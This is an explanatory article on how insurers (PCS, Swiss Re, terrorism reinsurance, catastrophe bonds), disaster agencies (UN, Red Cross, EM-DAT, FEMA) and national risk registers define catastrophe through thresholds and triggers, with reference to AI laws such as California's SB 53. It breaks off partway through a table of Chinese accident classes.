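# How insurers, disaster agencies and national risk registers define catastrophe, and what AI law has taken from them

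## What a legal definition of catastrophe has to do

A legal definition of catastrophe is a rule for telling the very largest harms from ordinary ones so that somebody can act on the distinction. Insurers, disaster agencies and governments wrote such rules long before anyone wanted them for artificial intelligence. Insurers needed to decide who pays for a loss, disaster agencies who comes to help, and governments what to prepare for. In the 2020s, legislators began writing their own definitions for harms that AI systems might cause. By then, the older definitions already disagreed with one another.

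Suppose a cyberattack disables the control systems of a region's power and water companies. Nothing burns or explodes, but forty people die, losses come to $3 billion, and for two weeks the region's hospitals have more patients than they can treat.

This meets the United Nations' definition of a disaster. The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the glossary of the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), defines a disaster as a "serious disruption of the functioning of a community or a society", with no minimum number of deaths. The notes to the entry mention effects that exceed what a community can cope with on its own, which fits overwhelmed hospitals well.

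In the United States, the same event might not be a "major disaster", the legal category that opens the widest range of federal aid. Under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster-relief statute, that category covers natural catastrophes and, whatever the cause, fires, floods and explosions. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (2023) notes that an explosion that killed 50 people could qualify, but arguably not an event in which a driver killed 50 people with a vehicle. A cyberattack that caused no fire or explosion might not qualify either.

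The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) scores the impact of national risks out of 5. In its table of example indicators, 40 deaths score 2 and a loss in the billions of pounds scores 4. The top score, "catastrophic", starts above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds. The overall score draws on seven kinds of impact, including essential services, so disruption to hospitals could raise it.

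Under California's SB 53, an AI safety law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the financial loss alone could be enough to meet the definition, since the threshold for property damage is $1 billion. But the attack would count only if a very large AI model had played one of a few listed roles in it.

### The basic vocabulary

UNDRR defines a hazard as a "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may kill, injure, destroy property or disrupt society. The definition includes earthquakes, pathogens, dam failures and chemical spills, but not armed conflict. In the imagined event, the hazard is the attack on the control systems.

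Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, which here means the forty deaths, the $3 billion and the hospitals. Likelihood is the chance that it happens, and it means little without a stated period. British officials estimate the chance of an accident or a natural event over five years, but the chance of a deliberate attack over two, because malicious threats can change much faster. Severity and likelihood also vary independently. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates both a pandemic from an unknown pathogen and a national power outage as catastrophic in impact, but it puts the pandemic's likelihood at 5–25% and describes the outage as low-likelihood.

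A threshold is the number of deaths or injuries, or the amount of losses, at which an event counts as a catastrophe. A trigger is the condition that sets off a legal or contractual consequence, such as a payment, a report or a declaration. People confuse the two because a law or contract can use one number for both, but they are often separate. On the British scale, the 1,001st death crosses a threshold but triggers nothing, because the scale exists for comparison. Some insurance contracts have a trigger but no threshold, so the insurer pays when a storm reaches a certain strength, whatever the storm destroys. In the US disaster system, damage per resident serves as a threshold, but officials use it only to advise the President, whose declaration is the trigger for federal aid.

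A casualty figure is hard to use unless the reader knows whether it counts the dead, the injured or both, and official documents differ on this. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) counts deaths separately from "casualties", which include people with illness, injury or mental health effects. The US regulation on disaster requests, eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration*, uses "Casualties" as a heading for the missing, the injured and the dead. SB 53 combines deaths and serious injuries in one count and sets the threshold at more than 50 people, so forty deaths alone would fall short, but forty deaths and eleven serious injuries would meet it.

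### Four jobs

A legal definition of catastrophe needs the most precision when it triggers a payment, because one party to the contract loses money whenever the other receives it. Under Jamaica's catastrophe bond, for example, investors put up $150 million through the World Bank, and they lose some or all of it to Jamaica if a sufficiently strong hurricane strikes. The contract measures strength by the air pressure at the storm's centre, which is usually lower when winds are faster. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024) reports that the bond divides the country into 19 sub-areas, each with its own minimum pressure, and pays only if the storm's pressure falls below the minimum in at least one of them.

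Hurricane Beryl passed south of Jamaica in July 2024. Conor Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, gives an estimate of damage and loss of 1.1% of GDP. He notes that the country narrowly missed a $45 million payment from its catastrophe bond, although several of its other disaster funds did activate. A Moody's researcher said in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) that the pressure was one or two millibars too high in one or two zones. Fifteen months later Hurricane Melissa met the conditions for a full payout, and the World Bank (2025) announced that Jamaica would receive $150 million. Neither result depended on counting the dead or adding up the losses. This makes payment faster but creates what insurers call basis risk, the risk that the payment and the actual loss diverge. The actuary Xuan You, in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, treats this as the central trade-off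 in such contracts, and one that many new buyers will not know well.

Deciding whether to call in outside help means comparing the damage with what local responders can manage. A US governor who asks for a major disaster declaration must find that an effective response is beyond the state and its local governments. As one measure, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) divides the estimated cost of public assistance by the state's population. The indicator for fiscal 2026 is $1.97 per resident, according to the National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026), so a state of ten million people would reach it at about $20 million. The calculation excludes private losses, so an attack that killed many people and bankrupted many firms could fall below the indicator if it left roads and public buildings intact.

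Whoever draws this line also decides who pays for everything below it, and Congress has redrawn it for that reason. Until 1988 the list of major disasters ended with the words "or other catastrophe". Congress removed them after administrations had used them to send aid after human-caused events, which a Senate report said had strained programs designed for natural ones. When Michigan asked for a major disaster declaration over the contaminated water in Flint, FEMA refused because the contamination was neither a natural disaster nor the result of fire, flood or explosion. The governor appealed, arguing that the case was like a flood, and lost. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA also refused Florida's request for a more limited emergency declaration after the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, saying the state had not shown that the response was beyond its capacity.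 The line is still disputed. Supporters of a higher per-resident figure told a federal review council in 2026 that it would direct aid to truly catastrophic events, while the National League of Cities warned that smaller and rural places could find it harder to qualify.

Ranking risks for planning requires less precision. The British register for 2026 covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, which officials place on one grid of likelihood against impact so that planners can compare, for example, a flood with a cyberattack. For each, they assess a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Rating a risk "catastrophic" triggers no payment or reporting duty, so officials can change the rating as their understanding changes. In 2026 they raised the failure of water infrastructure to "catastrophic" after further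 analysis of its effects on essential services. Canadian officials rely on judgement even more openly. Under Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants discuss each hazard and then vote on its severity, on a scale from "limited" to "catastrophic". This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it would not work for deciding whether a bond pays out.

A definition can also help decide which companies owe duties to the public and what those duties are. California's SB 53 uses computing power and revenue to identify the companies, and its definition of catastrophic risk to determine what the largest of them must assess, publish and report. Precision matters here for a different reason than it does in a bond. A company has to know that a duty applies before it can comply, and somebody outside the company has to be able to check. Officials who review the computing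 and revenue tests each year must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

### Before and after the event

People who apply a definition after an event can wait for a count. They may disagree about what to include (for example, whether a patient who died because an ambulance came late is one of the forty), but they have bodies, invoices and hospital records as evidence. Their main problem is delay. US officials assess damage before they recommend a major disaster declaration, and reimbursement after that is so slow that the 2026 review council proposed to stop basing public assistance on damage assessments. NACo's *FEMA review council releases final report recommending sweeping changes* explains that states would instead receive money within 30 days of a declaration, based on preset criteria such as wind speed or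 flood depth. This would apply the Jamaican bond's method to public aid, and would bring basis risk with it.

Before the imagined cyberattack there were no deaths or damage to count, so anyone applying a definition then would have needed to forecast how many people such an attack could kill, how much it could destroy, and how probable it was. British officials produce forecasts of this kind with data, modelling and expert analysis. For deliberate attacks, they consider the attackers' intentions and abilities and how exposed the targets are. The result is a percentage, and officials attach a confidence rating to it because the evidence is much better for some percentages than for others.

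American disaster law has handled the same difficulty by doing without a numerical threshold. The 1950 statute covered a catastrophe that "is or threatens to be" severe enough for federal help. Since 1974 the definition of a major disaster has required an event that "causes damage", so the event must already have happened. The separate category of "emergency" still covers threats, since it includes action to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". A President can declare an emergency before a hurricane reaches land, and FEMA applies no per-resident formula when it advises on one. The law leaves the decision to the President's discretion and provides more limited aid than for a major disaster.

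Mistakes in a forecast are also harder to detect than mistakes in a death count. A later count can correct the death toll, but if a forecaster gives a disaster a 2% chance over five years and it doesn't happen, that doesn't show whether the estimate was right, too high or too low. This is a serious weakness in a rule that imposes duties, because a regulator who thinks a company has underestimated a risk may have no event to cite as evidence.

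AI legislation needs a definition of catastrophe because legislators want developers to act before the worst harms happen, and need to separate those harms from ordinary software failures. The definition therefore applies mainly to forecasts, but it may also be needed after harm occurs. Under California's SB 53, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized is an incident the developer must report. The main instruments are SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act.

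## Insurers: a catastrophe is a loss above a set sum

Insurers define catastrophe by a sum of money because a contract either pays or doesn't, and the losing side will want to check why. A figure such as $25 million leaves much less room for a lawsuit than a word such as "severe", provided that both sides accept the same count of the losses.

When Typhoon Jebi struck Japan in 2018, no independent body reliably estimated the insurance industry's total loss, which investment funds and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) needed to know. *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*, a guide to the data company Verisk's loss estimates, reports that some parties ended up in disputes and some had "trapped collateral", money that stays locked in a contract until it is clear who is owed what. Verisk began publishing estimates for Japan in 2019.

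Insurers also care how many customers claim at once. In an ordinary year most policyholders have no losses, and their premiums pay for the few who do. A hurricane upsets this arrangement because it damages thousands of homes in a day. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see the same risk in AI because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

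### Three working definitions

The figure of $25 million comes from Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of Verisk that has estimated American catastrophe losses since 1949. In Artemis' *How PCS integrates Contributor, Verisk, and Public Data to define industry losses*, Harry White of Verisk gives three tests for a catastrophe in the United States. PCS must expect the event to cause more than $25 million in insured losses, affect most of the insurance market, and produce a significant number of claims. PCS assigns a serial number to any event that meets all three tests.

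These tests exclude losses that are large but concentrated. If a fire destroys a single factory and costs its insurers $300 million, PCS records it in a separate database of large losses. A hailstorm that causes $30 million in insured damage to roofs and cars across three states counts as a catastrophe.

PCS makes this decision before the claims are in, so the threshold applies to an estimate at first. PCS estimates the total by surveying insurers and scaling up their answers. If companies with 80% of the home-insurance market report $1 billion in losses, it estimates $1.25 billion for the whole market. PCS usually publishes its first figure about two weeks after the event, and for larger events it repeats the survey until the answers stop changing much. That took four months for Hurricane Irene and about two years for Hurricane Katrina.

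The threshold also varies widely by country. Verisk lists C$25 million for Canada, 300 million pesos for Mexico and US$2 billion for Japan. A typhoon that cost insurers $1 billion in Japan would not qualify, even though that loss is forty times the American threshold. PCS introduced the Japanese service with a quicker method, which relies on a panel of companies and expert judgement, and in 2022 it was already looking for ways to lower the threshold. The differences should therefore not be read as a judgement about how much harm a country can bear.

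The reinsurer Swiss Re uses a broader definition in *sigma*, its series of studies on disasters worldwide. An event qualifies if it reaches any one of several thresholds, so deaths alone can be enough. The table shows the thresholds for 2015 (Swiss Re, 2016) and 2025 (Swiss Re Institute, *sigma No 1/2026*, 2026).

| What *sigma* counts | Threshold for 2015 | Threshold for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insured losses, shipping disasters | $19.7 million | $27.4 million |
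| Insured losses, aviation disasters | $39.3 million | $54.9 million |
| Insured losses, other events | $48.8 million | $68.1 million |
| Total economic losses | $97.7 million | $136.3 million |
| People dead or missing | 20 | 20 |
| People injured | 50 | 50 |
| People made homeless | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The money thresholds rose by about 40% over the decade, roughly in line with US inflation, while the human thresholds did not change. PCS has kept its American threshold at $25 million since at least 2001, so inflation makes it a little easier each year for a storm to qualify. The Swiss Re Institute warns that a fixed threshold biases long-run comparisons of how much catastrophes contribute to insurance claims.

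*sigma* recorded 280 catastrophes that met its thresholds in 2025, 90 of them man-made. It excludes war, and its insured losses omit life insurance and liability insurance, the second of which covers claims when somebody sues a policyholder. Omitting liability lets the institute publish sooner, but the institute acknowledges that doing so tends to understate the cost of man-made disasters. The understatement could be large for an AI failure, because lawsuits against the developer and its customers might account for much of the insured cost.

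The cyberattack imagined earlier, with forty deaths and $3 billion in losses, would count as a catastrophe in *sigma* because the deaths are twice its threshold, unless the institute treated the attack as an act of war. PCS would ignore the deaths. Verisk's threshold for a cyber catastrophe is $250 million in insured losses, which the attack would reach if insurance covered about 8% of the total.

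For terrorism, American law requires an official decision as well as losses above fixed sums. Insurance against terrorism almost disappeared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 Congress promised to share insurers' losses from future attacks. The government shares losses only if the Secretary of the Treasury certifies the event as terrorism. According to the Treasury Department, the Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security before certifying an event.

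The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* sets out the losses required before the government pays. The Secretary can certify an attack only if it caused more than $5 million in losses, which the Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* specifies must be insured losses. Insured losses from all certified attacks in the year must also exceed $200 million, the "program trigger", which a 2015 law raised gradually from $100 million (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums on the types of insurance the act covers, and the government pays 80% of its losses above that.

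Suppose an insurer collects $500 million in those premiums and loses $300 million in a certified attack. Its deductible is $100 million. The government pays 80% of the remaining $200 million, which is $160 million, and the insurer bears $140 million in all. If the Secretary had declined to certify the attack, the government would have paid nothing.

The act also caps what the government and insurers owe at $100 billion of insured losses. If an attack caused more than that, policyholders would bear the losses above the cap unless Congress voted extra money.

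No payment has yet depended on these sums. Hemenway noted in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026) that no certified attack had ever triggered the program. The program expires at the end of 2027. On December 8, 2026, the House passed a Senate bill extending it to 2034, and the bill then went to the President for signature (Hemenway, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*, 2026). An earlier House bill proposed raising the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026).

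In one documented case, PCS took a loss threshold from a statute. When it began to track terrorism losses in the United States, it set the threshold at $5 million instead of its usual $25 million. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that PCS chose the figure to match the act, partly to support the Treasury with loss estimates.

### What makes a catastrophe bond pay

The insurer and the investors in a catastrophe bond must agree on its trigger, and their choice depends on what each most wants to avoid.

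Under an indemnity trigger, the bond pays according to the insurer's own losses. If its hurricane claims exceed an agreed sum, the insurer keeps some or all of the investors' money. Payment follows loss closely, so there is little basis risk. But the insurer handles the claims itself, and investors may worry that it will settle them generously when somebody else is paying. Both sides also have to wait for the claims to come in.

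An industry-loss trigger uses the losses of the whole market, often as PCS estimates them. Suppose a bond starts to pay when the industry's loss reaches $20 billion and pays in full at $30 billion. If PCS estimates $24 billion, the investors lose 40% of their money. A single insurer can do little to inflate that figure, because PCS draws on data from about 150 companies across the country. But the insurer accepts some basis risk, because a storm that hits the towns where most of its customers live may bring it very heavy claims while the industry's total stays below $20 billion. A revision can also trigger the bond, for example if PCS raises its estimate from $19 billion to $21 billion some months after the storm.

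The third kind of trigger uses a physical measurement, such as air pressure, which Jamaica's bond uses. It's the hardest for either side to influence, but it carries the most basis risk.

Trout and colleagues propose catastrophe bonds, among other measures, to cover the most extreme AI risks. A physical trigger would be difficult to write for most of these risks. Hours of downtime might work for an outage, but it's hard to think of an equivalent measurement for a large fraud or an engineered pathogen. An industry-loss trigger looks more practical, though somebody would have to publish a trusted estimate of AI losses. Japan lacked such an estimate for typhoons in 2018.

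### How insurers attach a probability to a loss

Thresholds and triggers help classify an event after it happens. To decide in advance how much money to hold, an insurer uses exceedance probability, the chance that losses in a year reach or exceed a given amount.

Suppose that each year an insurer has a 10% chance of losing £100 million, a 1% chance of losing £1 billion, and a 0.5% chance of losing £3 billion. For simplicity, assume that no more than one of these losses happens in any year.

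| Loss | Chance in a year | Loss × chance | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 10% | £10 million | 11.5% |
| £1 billion | 1% | £10 million | 1.5% |
| £3 billion | 0.5% | £15 million | 0.5% |

The third column adds up to £35 million, the expected yearly loss. An insurer that charged less than this in premiums would lose money in the long run. But no year costs £35 million: most cost nothing, and an occasional one costs far more than the insurer has collected. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much the insurer should keep in reserve.

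The last column is more useful for that purpose. The chance of losing at least £1 billion is 1.5%, the sum of the 1% chance of the £1 billion loss and the 0.5% chance of the £3 billion loss. (It would be very slightly lower if the losses were independent and could happen in the same year.) The 1-in-200 loss is the largest amount the insurer has at least a 0.5% chance of losing in a year, here £3 billion.

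European Union and UK rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to absorb a year of losses so bad that it has only a 1-in-200 chance of happening. Many people take "1-in-200-year loss" to mean a loss that happens once every 200 years. But two such losses can occur in consecutive years, and the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 14%.

In the same example, if the insurer's analysts lowered the chance of the £3 billion loss from 0.5% to 0.4%, the expected yearly loss would fall by only £3 million, but the 1-in-200 loss would drop from £3 billion to £1 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare disaster that finely, so the capital requirement can depend on a distinction that the evidence doesn't support. In practice insurers model thousands of possible events, which makes the jumps smaller, but the result still depends on estimates for events that have rarely been observed.

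The standard also takes almost no account of losses beyond the 1-in-200 level. Adding a fourth possibility to the original three, a 0.1% chance of losing £50 billion, more than doubles the expected yearly loss, to £85 million. The insurer would almost certainly fail if that event happened. But the 1-in-200 loss is still £3 billion, so the standard requires no more capital. This is defensible for a rule about the solvency of individual companies, since no insurer can hold money against everything, but it would be a strange way to decide which disasters a society should worry about.

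Insurers use the same method for the whole world. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2026), summarized by Carrier Management (2026), estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year. Losses have a 1-in-100 chance of reaching $477 billion in a given year, nearly three times the average, and a 1-in-250 chance of reaching $606 billion.

Legislators have also written exceedance probability into law. Texas requires the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association to have enough funds to cover at least its 1-in-50 loss, an amount it would expect its losses to exceed in no more than 2% of possible storm seasons. The law sets the probability, and computer models of hurricanes are used to calculate the sum. Insurance Journal's *TWIA Committee Recommends Method for Determining PML for 2026 Storm Season* (2025) describes how a committee recommends which models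 to use and how to turn their results into one figure. Using a different model can change how much the association must raise.

The method depends on how well anyone can model the hazard. Hurricane modellers have long records and a good deal of physics to work from. For floods in the United States, the Swiss Re Institute puts the range of plausible average losses at about a third of the central estimate, and it expects the uncertainty to grow. For terrorism, insurers say they cannot model the hazard alone. "Storms don't choose their targets," Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies told Hemenway. "Terrorists do." Insurers therefore asked the government to share terrorism losses, which Congress defined by certification and fixed sums, without reference to probability.

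### Extending the method to cyberattacks

Cyberattacks don't fit definitions written for storms, because one attack can reach companies in many countries over several weeks. PCS therefore dropped the requirement that losses share a time or place. Its definition of a cyber catastrophe requires losses to share "a common source, cause, scenario, or mechanism", and to affect more than one insurer and more than one policyholder. The section "One event or many small harms" covers how contracts in general define a single event.

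In Britain, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit organisation backed by the insurance industry, began rating cyber events in February 2025. Its scale runs from 1 (least severe) to 5, based on the financial loss to British organisations and the number affected. The centre considers events that could cost more than £100 million and affect several organisations, and a committee of specialists decides the rating.

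In June 2025 the centre rated the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as a category 2 event, with an estimated cost of £270 million to £440 million. It treated them as one event because one group had claimed both, they happened close together, and the attackers used similar methods. That October it rated as category 3 an attack that had stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The centre estimated that this attack cost £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 British organisations, including suppliers and dealers.

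These ratings cover losses that PCS would leave out. If a small supplier has no cyber insurance and the carmaker stops ordering parts, the supplier's losses count towards the centre's total but not towards an insured loss. The centre's scale is therefore closer to a measure of national harm, but it is still financial, so the forty deaths in the imagined attack on power and water companies would not raise its category.

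### Harm to people without insurance

In April 2019, suicide bombers killed more than 250 people in churches and hotels in Sri Lanka. Verisk's guide says that PCS considered the attacks for its global terrorism service but did not designate them as an event, because it concluded that insured losses would fall short of $25 million. The decision followed PCS's rules, but it illustrates the main objection to defining catastrophe by insured loss, which is that insured loss depends on how much insurance people had as well as on how badly the event hurt them.

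The effect shows up across continents. In the *sigma* figures for 2025, Asia had 71% of the people dead or missing in catastrophes but 7.5% of the insured losses, while North America had about 3% of the dead or missing and 80% of the insured losses. PreventionWeb reports that insurance covered about 49% of the world's economic losses from natural catastrophes that year, the highest share on record. It adds that 80–90% of such losses in emerging economies are typically uninsured.

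Rich places also have gaps in insurance cover. In California, only 12% of residential policies included earthquake cover in 2024, down from 30% at the time of the Northridge earthquake in 1994. If an identical earthquake struck now, the insured loss would include a smaller share of the damage to homes.

Disaster agencies do not necessarily count the losses that insurers leave out. PCS excludes uninsured damage and publicly owned property, while FEMA's per-resident indicator excludes private losses. Both figures could therefore be low after a flood that ruined thousands of uninsured homes but spared roads and public buildings.

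Insurers reply that insured loss measures what they owe, which is what a contract has to establish, and that the parties can check it against records of claims and payments. Estimates of total economic loss are much weaker evidence. The Swiss Re Institute cautions that different sources estimate these losses in very different ways, so the figures give only the general order of magnitude. An investor who stood to lose $100 million would reasonably refuse a trigger based on such an estimate.

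That answer is a good one for a contract, but not for a law meant to protect the public, where a death matters whether or not the victim was insured. Swiss Re's own practice suggests the same. The Sri Lankan bombings killed more than ten times *sigma*'s threshold of 20 people, so they would count as a catastrophe even if insurers had paid nothing.

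## Disaster agencies: a catastrophe is more than a community can handle

Disaster agencies compare the harm with the resources of the people affected, because they have to decide when and where to send help. Suppose one flood leaves 2,000 people homeless in a large city, and another does the same in a remote district of 3,000 people with one clinic. The city could put them in hotels that evening and pay for repairs from its reserves. In the district, the homeless would probably include most of the nurses and firefighters, and repairs could cost more than the district raises in taxes in a year. Both floods would count as catastrophes in Swiss Re's *sigma*, whose threshold is 2,000 homeless, but an agency with only a few rescue teams to spare should send them to the district.

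The two places differ in their capacity to cope, which is what a community can handle with its own people, money and services. Brookings' *How do rural communities fit into FEMA's disaster response and recovery?* (2026) reports that response and recovery often cost far more than rural places can pay. Rural governments are also more likely to lack the staff to obtain and manage federal money.

### The UN and Red Cross definitions

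The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) defines a disaster as a serious disruption that exceeds a community's "capacity to cope using its own resources", as quoted in the Pediatric Pandemic Network's *What is a Disaster?*. The PS Centre, the Red Cross and Red Crescent body for psychosocial support, says the hazard can be natural, man-made or technological. It has stopped using the phrase "natural disaster" because human factors help determine whether a hazard becomes a disaster.

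The United Nations' 2009 definition also required losses beyond the community's ability to cope. The current definition, which the General Assembly adopted in 2017, covers disruption "at any scale", and only UNDRR's notes mention the ability to cope. If a flood closes half a city for a week and the city manages alone, the event is a disaster under the UN's definition but not under the IFRC's.

The UN still sorts disasters by size according to the outside help they require. A small-scale disaster affects only local communities, which need help from outside their area, while a large-scale disaster affects a society that needs national or international help. UNDRR also sorts disasters by speed. Droughts, rising seas and epidemics can cause slow-onset disasters, while its examples of sudden ones include chemical explosions and critical infrastructure failures. The last example is similar to the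 cyberattack imagined earlier. The OECD's definition of an "AI disaster" has similar wording (see "What AI laws took from these definitions").

European bodies also disagree about the test. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has collected their definitions. The Council of Europe's definition covers damage that local resources cannot relieve without outside help. The EU Civil Protection Mechanism, through which European countries send each other help, counts any situation that "has or may have a severe impact" on people, the environment or property. This definition leaves out capacity, but a government has to ask for help through the mechanism, and the request may be enough evidence that it cannot cope.

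### How EM-DAT decides what to count

Researchers who compare disasters across countries and decades cannot investigate each community's capacity to cope, so they need simpler rules. The best-known rules are those of EM-DAT, a disaster database that the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters in Belgium launched in 1988.

The formal definition in EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* is an event that "overwhelms local capacity" and makes a request for outside help necessary. To decide which events to record, however, the database relies on the criteria in EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*. An event needs to meet only one of them:

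- at least ten people dead or missing;
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless;
- a call for international assistance, or a declaration of emergency.

For older events without reliable figures, EM-DAT can fall back on descriptions such as "the worst disaster in a country or region".

Only the last of the three criteria has much to do with capacity. A bus crash that kills twelve people in a city of ten million would qualify, though the city's ambulances and hospitals could handle it easily. More troublingly, the criteria can exclude an event that a community cannot handle alone. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* describes a hypothetical village of 90 people where lightning kills nine. If the village cannot declare an emergency and gets by with help from nearby, the event stays out of the database, even though a tenth of the population has died. Counting all 90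 residents as affected would still leave the event below the threshold of 100. But if the help came from across an international border, even an informal request for it might count as a call for international assistance.

PreventionWeb rightly calls the numbers 10 and 100 arbitrary, as any cut-off would be, but researchers can at least apply them consistently. The greater harm comes when readers treat the database as a record of every place where people were overwhelmed.

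EM-DAT also excludes conflict, violence and terrorism, and it counts technological disasters only if they are accidental. It would therefore exclude the imagined cyberattack despite the forty deaths. If a faulty software update had disabled the same power and water systems, the deaths could have been enough for EM-DAT to include the event.

### From a governor's request to a declaration

In the United States, the capacity test is a legal step toward federal money. After a flood, officials inspect the damage. The Alabama Emergency Management Agency's *Stafford Act Declaration Process* describes how a team records the effects on people and public facilities and what federal assistance they may need. If the state concludes that the damage exceeds its resources, the governor can ask the President for federal assistance through FEMA's regional office.

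For a state to receive federal aid under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for declaration* (2021), its governor must find that the response is beyond the state's capabilities and must also take appropriate action under state law, including putting the state's emergency plan into effect. The law treats federal aid as a supplement to the state's own efforts.

FEMA then evaluates the request and makes a recommendation. The President either declares the disaster or denies the request, according to *Disaster Assistance* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A governor who shows a need for help may therefore still not receive it.

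FEMA uses different factors for its two main kinds of aid. The per-resident damage indicator applies to Public Assistance, which pays for clearing debris, emergency work and repairs to public infrastructure. The indicator rose to $2.01 on October 1, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026). FEMA multiplies it by the state's population at the last census to find how much damage the state should be able to manage alone. The table compares this amount for the most and least populous states with a flood that causes $10 million in eligible public costs.

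| State | Population, 2020 census | Damage the state should manage alone | A $10 million flood, as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 39,538,223 | $79.5 million | 13% |
| Wyoming | 576,851 | $1.16 million | 862% |

A flood that would be strong evidence for a declaration in Wyoming would be weak evidence in California. In 1999 FEMA also set a minimum of $1 million in damage, believing that even the smallest state could cover that much, and it has never raised the minimum. Wyoming's figure is now above $1 million, so the minimum no longer affects any of the fifty states.

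A low statewide average can conceal severe damage in one town. Federal regulations (eCFR) direct FEMA to consider local damage as well, noting that it has sometimes reached tens or even hundreds of dollars per resident while the statewide figure was low. FEMA's separate indicator for counties is now $5.03 per resident. With the populations in the Maryland Department of Emergency Management's *FEMA PA Thresholds and Indicators FFY2025*, that comes to about $97,000 for Kent County and $5.3 million for Montgomery County, which has 55 times as many people.

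The size of the disaster also affects how much the federal government pays after a declaration. It usually pays 75% of eligible public costs. For disasters declared in 2026, FEMA recommends a higher share, up to 90%, once federal spending reaches $189 per state resident. Wyoming would reach that level at about $109 million and California at about $7.5 billion.

### Whether the indicator measures capacity

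The indicator is less closely tied to capacity than its place in the process suggests. FEMA began using it informally in 1986 and set it at $1 per resident, which it considered a reasonable share of the average American's income in 1983. That was also about 0.1% of states' general fund spending. FEMA did not change the figure until 1999, by which time consumer prices had risen 51%. It has adjusted the indicator for inflation since then, but has never corrected for those thirteen years. Doing so now would raise it to about $3.04.

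FEMA tried to correct this in 2020. Its *Cost of Assistance Estimates in the Disaster Declaration Process* proposed to account for the inflation that had been left out and to adjust each state's figure for its total taxable resources, a measure that includes business income and undistributed corporate profits. Two states with equal populations can differ a good deal in how much money they could raise. FEMA acknowledged that its existing figures did not accurately measure what states could handle, and that it might be recommending aid for events well within their means. In August 2026, the regulation still contained the old formula.

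The figure matters in practice even though it is only advisory. Damage exceeded the state's indicator in 494 of the 589 major disasters declared between 2005 and 2014, or 84%. The other 95 were declared even though damage did not exceed it. FEMA takes this as evidence that exceeding the indicator is closely tied to receiving aid. But the count covers only successful requests, so it doesn't show how many states exceeded the indicator and were refused.

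Some of those exceptions may be justified, because FEMA considers other evidence. It subtracts the insurance that a state had or should have had, and gives credit for precautions that reduced damage, such as a building code. It also considers other disasters from the previous twelve months, since a state that has just paid for one flood may be unable to pay for a second.

For Individual Assistance, which helps households, FEMA comes closer to measuring capacity directly. The principal factors are the state's ability to raise revenue and the uninsured losses of homes and belongings. If those leave the need unclear, FEMA considers how many residents are poor, disabled, over 65 or 18 and under, and whether services such as hospitals and water treatment have been out for more than 72 hours. It also considers the number of people missing, injured or dead, but sets no minimum. FEMA would treat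 forty deaths as a possible sign that a state needs more help, not as the definition of a catastrophe.

### The "catastrophic incident"

After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress added another term, "catastrophic incident", to the laws that govern FEMA. As reproduced by OpenJurist, it means a natural disaster, an act of terrorism or another man-made disaster that results in "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage or disruption" and severely affects the population, infrastructure, the environment, the economy, national morale or government functions in an area. The statute sets no numerical thresholds for any of these.

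The U.S. Code contains a second, slightly different version of the definition. The first gives mass evacuations as an example of a severe effect on the population, while the second lists them as an alternative to casualties or damage. An evacuation that saved everyone could therefore fit the second version more easily.

Either version would fit the imagined cyberattack better than "major disaster", because neither requires a fire, flood or explosion when the cause is human. But meeting this definition does not make a state eligible for major disaster aid. Officials mainly use the definition to plan for events that would overwhelm their ordinary arrangements.

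A planner still has to decide whose arrangements to consider. Washington State's Statewide Catastrophic Incident Planning Team (2016) adopted the federal definition and added five characteristics of its own. It describes a catastrophe as both larger than a disaster and different in kind. The team acknowledges that an event could be catastrophic for one tribal nation or local government and not for another, but it judges events from the point of view of the whole state. This is practical, but an event could destroy a small town without counting as catastrophic in the state's plans.

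### Fixed numbers in China

China uses fixed numerical thresholds to sort workplace and industrial accidents into four classes. The State Council, the country's central government, set these thresholds in its 2007 regulations on reporting and investigating production-safety accidents.

| Class | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more |
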